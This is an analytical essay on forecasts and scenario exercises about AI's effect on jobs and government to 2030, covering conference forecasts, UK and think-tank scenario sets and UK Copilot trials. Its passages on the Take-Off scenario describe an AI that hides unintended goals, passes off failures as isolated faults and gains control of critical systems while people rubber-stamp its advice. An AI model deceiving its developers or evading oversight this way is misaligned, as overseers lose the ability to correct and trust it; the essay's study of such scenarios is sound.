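The reasoning above treats the forecast as an average, but the attendees' 6.39% was a median, the value that is as likely to be too low as too high. A median hardly depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. In the example above, the median rise would be 0 points, because the lowest level has more than half of the probability. For the median to be 2 points with 40% on the middle level, the highest level must have a probability between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the median is 2 points, but the average rise is 11.3 points.

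The same thing happens when organisers take a median across people. If 20 attendees had forecast a rise of 2 points and the other ten a rise of 35, the median would have been 2. So the conference's modest figure doesn't show that attendees dismissed mass unemployment. To test that, organisers would have done better to ask attendees how likely the rate was to exceed, say, 20%.

The Metaculus page with the question on replaced workers also has questions of this kind about the United States. Forecasters there gave a 1% chance that US employment would fall below 30% by 2030, about half its usual level, and a 16% chance that 20 million Americans would lose their jobs in a single quarter before 2030, whatever the cause. Only 36 people had answered the first question and 33 the second.

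Separating the two kinds of claim also makes a forecast easier to update. By 2026, AI could act independently, so it exceeded the lowest level in at least one respect. If the forecaster from the example now rules that level out, her other two probabilities scale up to 92% and 8%. Her expected rise in unemployment goes from 2 points to 4.6, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what would happen at any level.

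Nobody can score a conditional claim if its condition never comes about. If AI falls short of the highest level in 2030, the 40% will be neither right nor wrong, and critics will only be able to challenge the reasoning behind it. Readers can also easily mistake a condition for a cause. Metaculus now asks for employment forecasts under conditions such as strong economic growth, as *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes. Forecasters might expect fewer jobs under strong growth because they take the growth as a sign that AI has become very productive, not because they think growth destroys jobs.

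### Slow adoption

Probability can reconcile the essays with the forecasts, but it may not be why they differ. Cheng and colleagues emphasise adoption instead. Attendees expected infrastructure and institutional inertia to keep AI from spreading widely by 2030, even if its abilities advanced quickly.

The debate on the labour share depended on the same point. Attendees who argued that it would rise said that significant effects were unlikely by 2030 and that AI could meanwhile make workers more productive. Some added that the "true" labour share would rise because prices would fall. That argument is weak, since lower prices increase what both profits and wages can buy and do not change how income is divided between them. The other side argued that AI was already starting to replace workers instead of assisting them, for example in call centres, and that the share falls if the economy grows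 but pay does not. If workers receive 52 out of every 100 dollars of output, and output rises to 110 while their pay stays the same, their share drops to about 47%.

Opinion converged on little change in the labour share. Sceptics said it had stayed flat through earlier upheavals, including the arrival of the internet. But evidence in the ILO's 2024 update suggests that automation could be contributing to declines in the share.

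Slow adoption explains the low forecasts well, but it makes the forecast of 40% unemployment harder to defend, because that figure was also for 2030. If firms take many years to adopt new technology, even AI at the highest level should not raise unemployment to 40% by then unless it arrives early. Threshold's levels describe AI systems in 2030 and do not specify when they arrived. Systems that came out in 2026 would give firms four years to reorganise, while systems that came out in November 2029 would give them a few weeks. In the late case, unemployment might have risen by only 3 points by 2030. A forecaster who expected that could assign a 40% probability to each of the middle and highest levels and still expect an average rise of 2 points.

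Later forecasts also assume a delay. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will be 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One contributor expects slow adoption to limit the effects at first, but warns that firms that use AI heavily may force competitors to adopt it sooner.

### Numbers that did not follow from the essays

Attendees may instead never have connected the two exercises. People forecasting an official statistic often look up the latest value and adjust it a little, which they can do without considering what they wrote about the highest level an hour earlier. The schedule may have encouraged this, because attendees got the forecasting questions on the first day, before they had drawn any diagrams or held the debates. However, they may have had time to revise their forecasts. Metaculus' *What will the global labor share of gross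 domestic product be* (2024), which appears to be the conference's version of the labour-share question, stayed open until 21 November. Its final estimate was 50.7%.

A consistency check would settle the matter. Each person would give a probability for every level and forecast unemployment both at each level and overall, with the forecasts given as averages. Someone who put 20% on the highest level and 40% on the middle one, and accepted the rises in the worked case, would have to forecast an overall rise of 7.8 points, so a forecast of 2 would be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues' summary includes no probabilities for the levels, so readers cannot run this check on the attendees.

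*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to doing so. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it questioned 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry or AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. It asked the same people for both unconditional forecasts and forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

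The pattern from Boston reappeared. According to the working paper of the same title, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. They expected labour force participation to decline slightly, about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. Experts forecast substantial economic effects if progress was rapid, but the economists gave that scenario a probability of 14%, which helps explain why their overall forecasts stayed near the trend. If rapid progress added two percentage points to annual growth, a 14% chance of it would add less than 0.3 points to the average.

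This makes it more plausible that the Boston attendees were also consistent, but doesn't prove it, because the survey covered the US economy, had different respondents and took place a year later.

### Who was in the room

A conference on transformative AI attracts people who already think the subject matters. Convergence Analysis's *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes Threshold 2030 as "expert field-building", which suggests that the organisation also chose attendees for the network they could form. Such a group may well write more dramatic essays than a random sample of labour economists.

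The essays and the forecasts came from the same conference, so selection cannot easily explain why they differ. It could if the people who wrote the most alarming essays skipped the forecasting. Twenty-one people forecast the labour share and only 15 forecast how many workers AI would replace, so a few absences could move a median.

The public versions of the questions provide a rough check on whether the attendees' forecasts were unusual. The public's unemployment forecast of 6.44% was almost identical to the attendees' 6.39%. On the labour share, 25 people on Metaculus gave a median of 52%, slightly above the 50.7% from the conference. The public expected AI to replace more workers, with a median of 14.1% on Metaculus against 9.75% at the conference, although the ranges overlap widely. People who volunteer forecasts about AI and jobs are not a cross-section of the public either, but there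 is no sign that the organisers had picked an unusually alarmed group.

The list of organisations at the conference leaves out trade unions and ordinary employers, such as hospitals and insurance companies, which would know how long it takes to bring a new system into a workplace and what staff do when it arrives. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a workshop where about a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others came from unions or civil society groups. The participants also worked through assumed versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's capability scenarios.

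## Combining several uncertainties into consistent worlds

At Threshold 2030, the organisers varied one factor, AI capability, and left attendees to make their own assumptions about the rest. The answers depended heavily on how quickly firms would adopt AI, which the organisers had not specified. Other exercises vary several factors at once. Planners call a factor a critical uncertainty if it strongly affects the outcome and nobody knows how it will develop. Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of possible worlds, many of which make no sense. To sort through them, planners can use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of outcomes, strike out those that contradict themselves, and choose a few of the remaining ones to write up.

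### Eight worlds from three questions

A scenario exercise might start with three questions about offices in 2030, each with two possible answers. AI is either weak, so that a person has to check all its work, or strong enough to do most office jobs alone. Offices either barely use it or use it widely. Job losses to AI are either light or heavy. Together, these answers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

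| World | AI | Use in offices | Job losses to AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | Hardly any | Light | Keep |
| B | Weak | Hardly any | Heavy | Strike out |
| C | Weak | Wide | Light | Keep |
| D | Weak | Wide | Heavy | Debatable |
| E | Strong | Hardly any | Light | Keep |
| F | Strong | Hardly any | Heavy | Strike out |
| G | Strong | Wide | Light | Keep |
| H | Strong | Wide | Heavy | Keep |

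Planners usually test pairs of answers instead of whole worlds. For example, "hardly any use" contradicts "heavy job losses", because AI cannot replace many people in offices that barely use it. This contradiction rules out worlds B and F, whatever the answer on capability.

World D is harder to judge. If a person has to check everything AI produces, mass redundancies look unlikely, but one checker might handle work that used to take five people. Two groups could apply the same method carefully and disagree about whether to keep D. World E, where AI is strong but offices barely use it, contains no contradiction.

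Testing pairs saves no effort in an example this small, which has 12 pairs of outcomes and eight worlds. With six uncertainties and five outcomes for each, there are 375 pairs and 15,625 worlds, and each pair that planners reject rules out 625 worlds.

### The first British set: 32, 13, five

For its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science collected 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops. Even with only two outcomes each, they would have produced more than 134 million combinations (2²⁷). The office therefore grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.

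For each of the five uncertainties, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At one end of the access scale, large technology companies own the leading systems and customers use them online. At the other, start-ups and open-source developers compete, and more people run models on their own machines. The office called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

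Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 32 combinations. The office tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office used the votes to choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. Finally, it replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5 to restore detail to the scenarios. The office combined workshops with formal analysis because it wanted both the insights of more than 70 experts and a structured way to examine how the uncertainties interact.

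The consistency tests depended on what those experts believed at the time. In 2023 they thought wide use of AI fitted best with access controlled by big companies, which are good at selling technology to a mass market. They thought open access fitted better with low use, because misuse of open systems would turn the public against AI. By 2026 the Government Office for Science instead expected capable, freely available models to broaden adoption, although it thought adoption could also be very high in a market that a few companies dominate. The newer view may well be right, and experts who repeated the 2023 exercise with it might not arrive at the same 13 combinations.

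All five scenarios in the first set scored 3 or lower on global cooperation, so officials could not use them to test a plan for a world in which countries work closely together on AI. The scores were low partly because the office chose to leave out largely favourable futures.

### Six scales in 2026

The office changed the list of uncertainties for its second set in response to comments from peer reviewers. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because a single score had combined how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. It moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, from access to capability, which they affect more directly. It also renamed safety "security". The new list has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations.

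The scales allow that many combinations, and the office probably never sifted a list that long. It says it used the same method as in 2023, but four of the five new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
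| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives, but an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3. The ends of each scale mark the lowest and highest outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means widespread use and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. A high score is not always good, since a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

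In Slow Burn, AI progress slows, organisations allow AI little autonomy, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, progress slows too, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms, people still oversee most of what AI does, and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI as capable as in Augmented Growth replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI surpasses human experts and gains control of critical systems during an arms race, while hiding goals that its developers never intended.

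Some of the new scores correct old ones. AI Disrupts the Workforce, the predecessor of Transformation Economy, had scored only 3 for use. The office raised this to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The same reasoning removes worlds B and F from the small example, but the 2023 tests had not applied it strictly enough. The office added Augmented Growth, the only entirely new scenario, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

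Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but differ on all five other scales, by as much as four points on cooperation. Comparing them therefore cannot show how much of the high unemployment in Transformation Economy comes from weaker cooperation and how much from two companies dominating the market. Separating the two effects would require a pair of scenarios that differ in only one respect.

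### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, partly because Norwegian planners had applied it successfully to security policy. The centre started with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment, and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped factors that matter mainly because they cause others on the list, such as a global recession, which would reduce AI funding. It also dropped factors that mostly result from others, including job losses and rapid uptake of AI. The British office treats job losses and AI uptake as separate uncertainties.

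Each of the nine factors is a yes-or-no question with a precise definition. For example, a "clear front-runner" exists if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and "powerful open-weight models" exist if anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train. These definitions will let readers check later which answers were right. Scores would be harder to check, because two people could easily disagree about whether the world of 2030 deserves a 3 or a 4 for security.

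Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations. The centre struck out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explained four of its decisions.

| What the centre struck out | Its reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner and a US lead over China of less than a year, without a multilateral safety agreement | The two cannot both be true while companies lead AI development | Inconsistent |
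| An escalating US-China AI race without AI that greatly speeds up AI research | AI would not become a high enough security priority | Implausible |
| No reliable way to give very capable AI its developer's goals, and no AI that greatly speeds up AI research | The problem matters less if AI does not become highly capable | Irrelevant |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Worlds with misuse matter more for policy, and the set had to stay small | Irrelevant |

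Only the case of the front-runner is a contradiction, and only on the unstated assumption that the front-runner is American. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China must be at least a year. If the front-runner is Chinese, the United States has no lead, and both answers can be yes.

The exclusion of an arms race without automated research is closer to a forecast. The British office judged a similar case differently. In Open Frontier, AI has the lowest capability score, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese camps. The centre says explicitly that unlikelihood was not its reason for dropping the combination of open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. So readers cannot conclude that the designers of a set built this way thought the missing worlds were impossible.

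These four rules alone would have left 210 of the 512 combinations. The centre grouped similar remaining combinations into about ten storylines, and its staff decided through discussion which differences mattered. For example, they did not write a separate storyline for each answer on open-weight models if the answer made little difference to the decisions governments would face.

The centre then asked 20 outside experts for comments, excluding people who worked directly for industry to keep commercial interests out. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some of the experts suggested a long rivalry in which both sides avoid fighting, so the centre wrote two endings, Hot War and Multipolar World.

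The finished set has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations introduces them with just two questions: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. The two endings of each scenario share the same early years, so a reader can see where they diverge. The British scenarios concentrate on 2030 itself and give less detail on how the world got there. Because of the shared openings, however, the centre's ten endings are less varied than ten separate worlds would be.

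These exercises also share contributors. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Bullock, who helped write the reports on the Ottawa and Boston events, were among the centre's experts. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, contributed as individuals. If the same rivalry between the United States and China appears in several sets, that is partly because the same people discussed it.

### Two factors, four worlds

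The World Economic Forum avoided having to eliminate combinations by using only two factors. One is AI progress, which can be exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills for an economy that relies on AI. Each factor has two outcomes, which gives four combinations, and the Forum kept them all.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
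|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress | Supercharged Progress: many jobs disappear, but workers adapt and new occupations grow quickly | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment soars |
| Incremental progress | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI work in teams, and most industries change gradually | Stalled Progress: skills are scarce, and only some firms and regions benefit |

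The choice of factors suited business readers. In a Forum survey of chief strategy officers, 72% named the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the most important trends for the next five years, and 24% named talent shortages and workforce changes. A grid like this is also easy to remember, and readers can see that it includes every combination.

But uncertainties left out of the grid can still affect its scenarios. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap. In The Age of Displacement, a few extremely powerful companies control the main models and set the cost of automation. In the grid, workers' skills separate these two worlds, but the difference in market power could explain much of the gap in outcomes. A company that compared the two worlds and concluded that training would protect its staff might be mistaking the effects of cheap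 AI for the effects of training.

The Forum notes that there is no authoritative global measure of AI literacy, so a company also cannot easily tell which column of the grid describes workforce readiness today.

| Exercise | Factors | Outcomes for each | Possible combinations | Published worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | 5 | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, second set | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 5 |
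| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 2 | 512 | 5, with two endings each |
| World Economic Forum | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

### Strong AI that few firms use

In the second British set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The set therefore has no counterpart to World E from the small example, where AI is strong but offices barely use it. The missing combinations, with capability of at least 3 and adoption of at most 3, make up 5,625 of the 15,625 possibilities, or 36%.

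The Government Office for Science generally expects greater capability to increase adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. In its high-adoption scenarios, it also assumes that AI will cost much less than an employee doing the same job. Firms that adopt AI early would then outcompete slower ones, and some would accept legal risks to get ahead.

Yet the office acknowledges that highly capable AI could still be less widely adopted if access to the best systems is tightly restricted, or if legal, cultural and organisational barriers persist. AI would then displace fewer workers than its abilities suggest.

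The first set included a world in which people respond to dangerous AI by using less of it. In this scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release powerful open-source models that behave erratically, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm. It scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. The office later merged it into what became Take-Off, because both scenarios dealt with AI that does not act as its developers intend. Take-Off kept the dangerous AI but scored 4 for use, so the merger removed the combination of dangerous AI and low use.

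This omission is serious, even though five scenarios cannot cover everything and the office's lowest adoption score still represents widespread use. Slow adoption was the main reason the Boston attendees gave for expecting modest effects by 2030, and the office itself reports that only about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, after three years of rapid progress. The timing in the scenarios makes the omission harder to justify. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work only from 2029 onwards, which leaves firms very little time to reorganise before 2030. Such a late arrival would naturally lead to low adoption, but the office assumes the highest score on the scale.

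The gap could affect planning. Suppose an official is designing a retraining scheme for displaced office workers. In the two scenarios where AI displaces the most people, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, it does so suddenly from 2029, so she might reasonably decide to have thousands of places ready as soon as AI reaches a certain capability. If firms then took another six years to reorganise, she would have paid for empty classrooms. None of the scenarios includes such a delay.

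The other exercises do not fill this gap. Businesses automate quickly in both of the Forum's worlds with exponential progress. The Centre for Future Generations does not ask about uptake separately, because it regards uptake as a result of capability, competition and other factors.

### Uncertainties that affect one another

The British office's glossary states that the uncertainties should "be independent of each other", but tables in an annex to the same report show how each one affects the others. Higher capability, for instance, tends to go with narrower access, weaker security and less cooperation between countries. Better security encourages adoption but also increases labour displacement, because secure systems need less human supervision.

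Uncertainties in a morphological analysis need to be separate, meaning that knowing one does not settle another, but they can still influence one another. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example, but a doctor records both height and weight because height does not determine weight. The influences between uncertainties give planners grounds for calling some combinations implausible.

Strong links between uncertainties reduce the number of distinct worlds. If the level of capability completely determined both adoption and labour displacement, only four uncertainties could vary freely, and the 15,625 combinations would shrink to 625.

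A more serious difficulty is that some links run in both directions. According to the annex, weak cooperation reduces security because countries in a race neglect safety, but poor security could also prompt countries to cooperate. This happens in Augmented Growth, where earlier AI incidents lead to shared standards. If weak security can lead to either more or less cooperation, the link cannot rule out any combination of the two, and the authors have to decide which story is convincing.

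Scenario writers have sometimes kept combinations that their own tables make doubtful. According to the annex, security depends on internationally agreed standards, yet Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. In the narrative, technical research has made AI follow its operators' intentions, although enforcing the same methods worldwide remains difficult. The annex also states that people are more likely to use systems they consider secure, yet Take-Off scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption. In that world, the AI hides its real goals and its failures look like isolated faults, so people trust a system they would otherwise avoid.

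The explanation for Take-Off is good, because people's willingness to use AI depends on how secure they think it is. A mechanical test of the scores would have excluded this combination, one of the most dangerous in the set. That is a strong reason to let experts overrule the tables, but outsiders then cannot reproduce the selection by following the published rules.

### Worlds without a British response

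Both British scenario sets leave out new UK policies so that officials can test their own. If the Transformation Economy scenario already included a retraining programme, an official testing her own programme could not separate the effects of the two.

Leaving out government action makes the scenarios less consistent. The Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030 to steer towards a better future. The omission is tolerable in a scenario where the worst disruption begins in 2029, since governments often need a year or more to pass a law. It is harder to accept in the outlooks to 2040, where unemployment can keep rising for a decade without intervention.

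The rule applies only to the United Kingdom, and other governments act freely. In Take-Off, for example, the American government partners with the country's leading AI companies, while China nationalises its AI sector. That is reasonable in a tool for British officials, who cannot control what those governments do.

The office does not apply the rule perfectly, however. In Augmented Growth, allies including the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom) have established shared safety standards for the most capable AI systems. The British government has apparently helped to set those standards, so an official who wanted to test the benefits of joining such an agreement would find that the UK had already joined.

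## Government use and private experimentation

The Government Office for Science left new UK policy out of its scenarios, yet two of them describe transformed public services. In those two, someone in government must have bought AI systems, tested them and changed how hospitals and offices work. Judging how far today's practice is from those worlds is easier if we separate five questions that scenarios often combine. A council planning office illustrates how the questions differ.

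| Question | In the planning office | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the task? | A system can draft a sound reply to an objection about a house extension | Tests against replies that planners wrote |
| Has anyone tried it? | Five planners use it for a month | Records of pilots and licences |
| Is it in routine use? | Every planner uses it most days | Staff surveys and usage logs |
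| How much may it do without approval? | It sends replies that no planner has read | The permissions that managers have set |
| Has a job gone? | The council employs fewer planners | Payroll and vacancy data |

Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that AI could support 40% of public-sector activities. This is an estimate of potential use and does not show how many offices have tried AI.

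The British adoption score combines routine use with autonomy, so different economies can get the same score. Open Frontier scores 3 because adoption is skewed towards digital industries, which often give AI a lot of autonomy. An economy in which nearly every firm used AI but checked all its work might also score 3, but would need different policies.

### From paperwork to political agendas

Attendees at Threshold 2030 described roles for AI in government that ranged from clerical help to something close to authorship. Cheng and colleagues summarise the modest end as better bureaucratic efficiency and policy analysis. For example, an official might have AI summarise 4,000 consultation responses and then write the advice herself.

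In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, public services are transformed. Patients get easier access to healthcare, with AI-driven diagnosis, new treatments and personal care plans. The Government Office for Science describes these benefits identically in both scenarios, although labour displacement scores 2 in one and 4 in the other, so patients benefit whether or not many office workers lose their jobs. Better services are also why public trust in AI is fairly high in Augmented Growth.

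The narratives omit the years of procurement and testing that would come before adoption. The rule against new UK policy is hard to apply to a state-run health service, where adopting AI is itself a government decision.

At Threshold's highest level, AI systems may largely write political agendas, while people oversee only critical decisions. An agenda determines which problems a government works on. A minister who picks three of ten proposals makes a real choice, but she cannot consider one that the system left out. Attendees also imagined AI systems in legal, financial and governance roles, perhaps with a limited legal personality like a company's. They thought AI was unlikely to have human-like rights by 2030.

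People can keep formal approval over decisions after they have lost real control. In Transformation Economy, people still approve high-level strategic decisions but override AI less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always rubber-stamp recommendations that they struggle to understand. Governments in both scenarios could comply with a law requiring a human signature, so a better measure of AI's autonomy in a ministry is how often officials change what it proposes.

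### What the British trials measured

Between September 2024 and March 2025, British departments gave thousands of staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches a department's files, and a person decides what to do with the result. Three evaluations measured the time saved in different ways.

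| Trial | Licences | Source of the data | Comparison with non-users | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 in 12 organisations | Survey near the end, 7,115 responses | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | One-week diaries, interviews, observed tasks | Six interviewees and five people in observed tasks | From 1.3 hours saved per draft to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
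| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, 19 interviews | Yes, but not randomised | 19 minutes a day |

The best-known estimate, an average saving of 26 minutes a day or 13 working days a year, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Survey respondents chose a band for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 36% of licence holders answered, and the average may be too high because people who found no use for the assistant had less reason to respond. If everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes, though that assumption is too pessimistic.

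Usage logs are inconclusive. About 80% of licence holders were active users, but a single use in 30 days was enough to count as active. A ministerial statement, published as UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology "robust", which is too strong for a survey that relied on users' own estimates and had no comparison group.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) went further by subtracting wasted effort. Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. If someone spent 20 minutes on a chart that would otherwise have taken an hour, and then used it, the department counted a saving of 40 minutes. If she threw the chart away, or made it only because she had Copilot, the department counted a loss of 20 minutes.

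This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The correction is clearly right for discarded work, but it may undervalue new tasks, since a meeting summary that nobody would have written by hand can still be useful.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, against more than 41 for the others, and wrote better summaries. They made slides about eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although users' diaries had shown time savings on data analysis. Eleven people are far too few to estimate an average, but the Excel result is still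 a good reason to distrust diaries, because people who feel that a task went quickly may not notice that the answer is wrong.

About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The two groups were about equally satisfied, which is some reassurance that enthusiasts did not inflate the results, although only 32% of licence holders returned a diary.

In the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), economists compared Copilot users with a large group of non-users. After adjusting for grade, age, type of job and other characteristics, they found that users spent 10 to 12 fewer minutes a day on routine tasks. When they also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimated saving rose to 19 minutes, the figure the department reports. The department's explanation is that people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these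 tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving unless the analysis adjusts for it.

That adjustment may have gone too far, because the department asked about interest in AI only after months of use. Half of the users recalled being extremely interested in a licence at the start, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. If using Copilot makes people keener, the analysis matches ordinary users with non-users who were already unusually keen. By the department's reasoning, those non-users would spend longer on the tasks, so the comparison would exaggerate the time saved. The lower estimate is therefore at least as defensible.

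The 19 minutes may not be a daily total. The department averaged its estimates for eight tasks, the highest of which was 26 minutes, so 19 looks like the saving on a typical task. Eight such savings would total more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users thought they saved over an hour. Those users would each have to save more than seven hours a day to bring the average that high. Either the eight estimates do not add up to a day's saving, or staff misjudge how long they spend on email.

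In all three evaluations, Copilot helped most with routine text. Policy teams in the cross-government trial found that it handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly, and legal and policy staff at Business and Trade found it less useful than their colleagues in human resources did. The assistant was therefore weakest at the work closest to setting a political agenda. These findings are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, which are much more capable than an office assistant from late 2024.

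### What happens to the saved time

The British government wants to save £45 billion a year through higher public-sector productivity, with AI central to the plan (Horton, 2025, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Civil servants using Copilot said they saved 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. Saving 6% of staff time would be worth £45 billion only if the public-sector pay bill were about £750 billion, far more than it actually is. Office assistants like Copilot could therefore supply only part of the target, even if every nurse and police officer saved as much time as these civil servants reported.

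Saved time also has to produce a benefit that taxpayers would notice. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time put it into other work, and around 60% used some of it to improve quality or to plan. That may be worthwhile, but it does not reduce spending. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The department had collected little data on the question, so this is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

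Unlike a private firm, a benefits office cannot lose customers to a cheaper rival if it wastes its savings. To save money from the 26 minutes, a department would have to leave posts unfilled or take on work that it would otherwise have hired people to do. The trials tested neither. They also provide little evidence about frontline services, since the Work and Pensions trial excluded staff in Jobcentres, where most of the public meets the department.

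### How firms and workers experiment

Official statistics capture some forms of private experimentation better than others, and pilots in established firms are the easiest to see. The Government Office for Science reports that in the British firms that use AI, less than a third of employees do so, which means a firm can truthfully tell a survey that it uses AI when most of its staff do not. About a quarter of British firms use AI. If they employed a quarter of all workers, at most about 8% of workers would be using AI through their employer. The real share is probably higher, because large firms adopt AI more often.

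Workers who use AI without approval cause the opposite error. An insurance clerk might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her personal account and send the polished answer as her own. Her employer would report in a survey that it does not use AI. The firm may break data-protection rules without knowing it, and because the clerk keeps the time she saves, nobody redesigns the job.

Employees clearly have the opportunity to use AI in secret. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and their number had doubled about every seven months since it passed 100 million. But that total includes people who use it outside work, so it cannot show how many employees use AI in secret. In the Business and Trade trial, some staff who had permission to use Copilot were less likely to use it if colleagues or line managers were hesitant about it. This is only a small clue about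 secret use, but disapproval may lead some employees to stop using AI and others to hide that they use it.

Start-ups can experiment with whole businesses. A new accountancy firm can build its work around AI from the first day, while an old one has to retrain staff and renegotiate contracts. But start-ups are fragile. In Slow Burn, many collapse after AI share prices fall in 2028.

Open-weight models allow experiments that no AI company can observe. A clinic could run one on its own computer, so patients' records never leave the building, and train it further on the clinic's letters. The clinic would also have to maintain the system and check its safety. The Government Office for Science estimates that the best closed models are about three months ahead of equivalent open-weight ones, a gap that matters to competing developers but hardly at all to an ordinary business. In Slow Burn, only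 a few firms run models themselves. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight systems are a main reason firms without large budgets can adapt AI to their own needs.

AI companies can study how customers use their systems, but they get no data when a clinic runs a model on its own machine. If open-weight models spread, company figures will increasingly understate AI use.

### Electricity, the internet and smartphones

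The Government Office for Science compares the speed of adoption in its scenarios with earlier technologies.

| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Use by businesses in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion have successfully integrated AI |
| Open Frontier | The internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority have built it into their work |
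| Augmented Growth | Smartphones in the 2010s | About half have adopted it |
| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | The majority use it |
| Take-Off | Unprecedentedly fast | Most use it |

Electrification was slow partly because factories had to be reorganized. Many owners first used one large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. AI should spread faster because it can be used on computers that offices already own. But a firm that adds a chatbot without changing its procedures will probably miss the larger gains, as those early factories did.

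The smartphone comparison suits individuals better than firms. People could buy a phone without legal review, and ChatGPT's growth shows that they have taken up AI just as freely. After each had passed 100 million, ChatGPT grew more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions. But a bank that wants to use AI to assess loans must first satisfy regulators and auditors.

Business surveys show a steadier rise. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census figures cited in Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach about 48% at the end of 2030, close to Augmented Growth. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about 83%.

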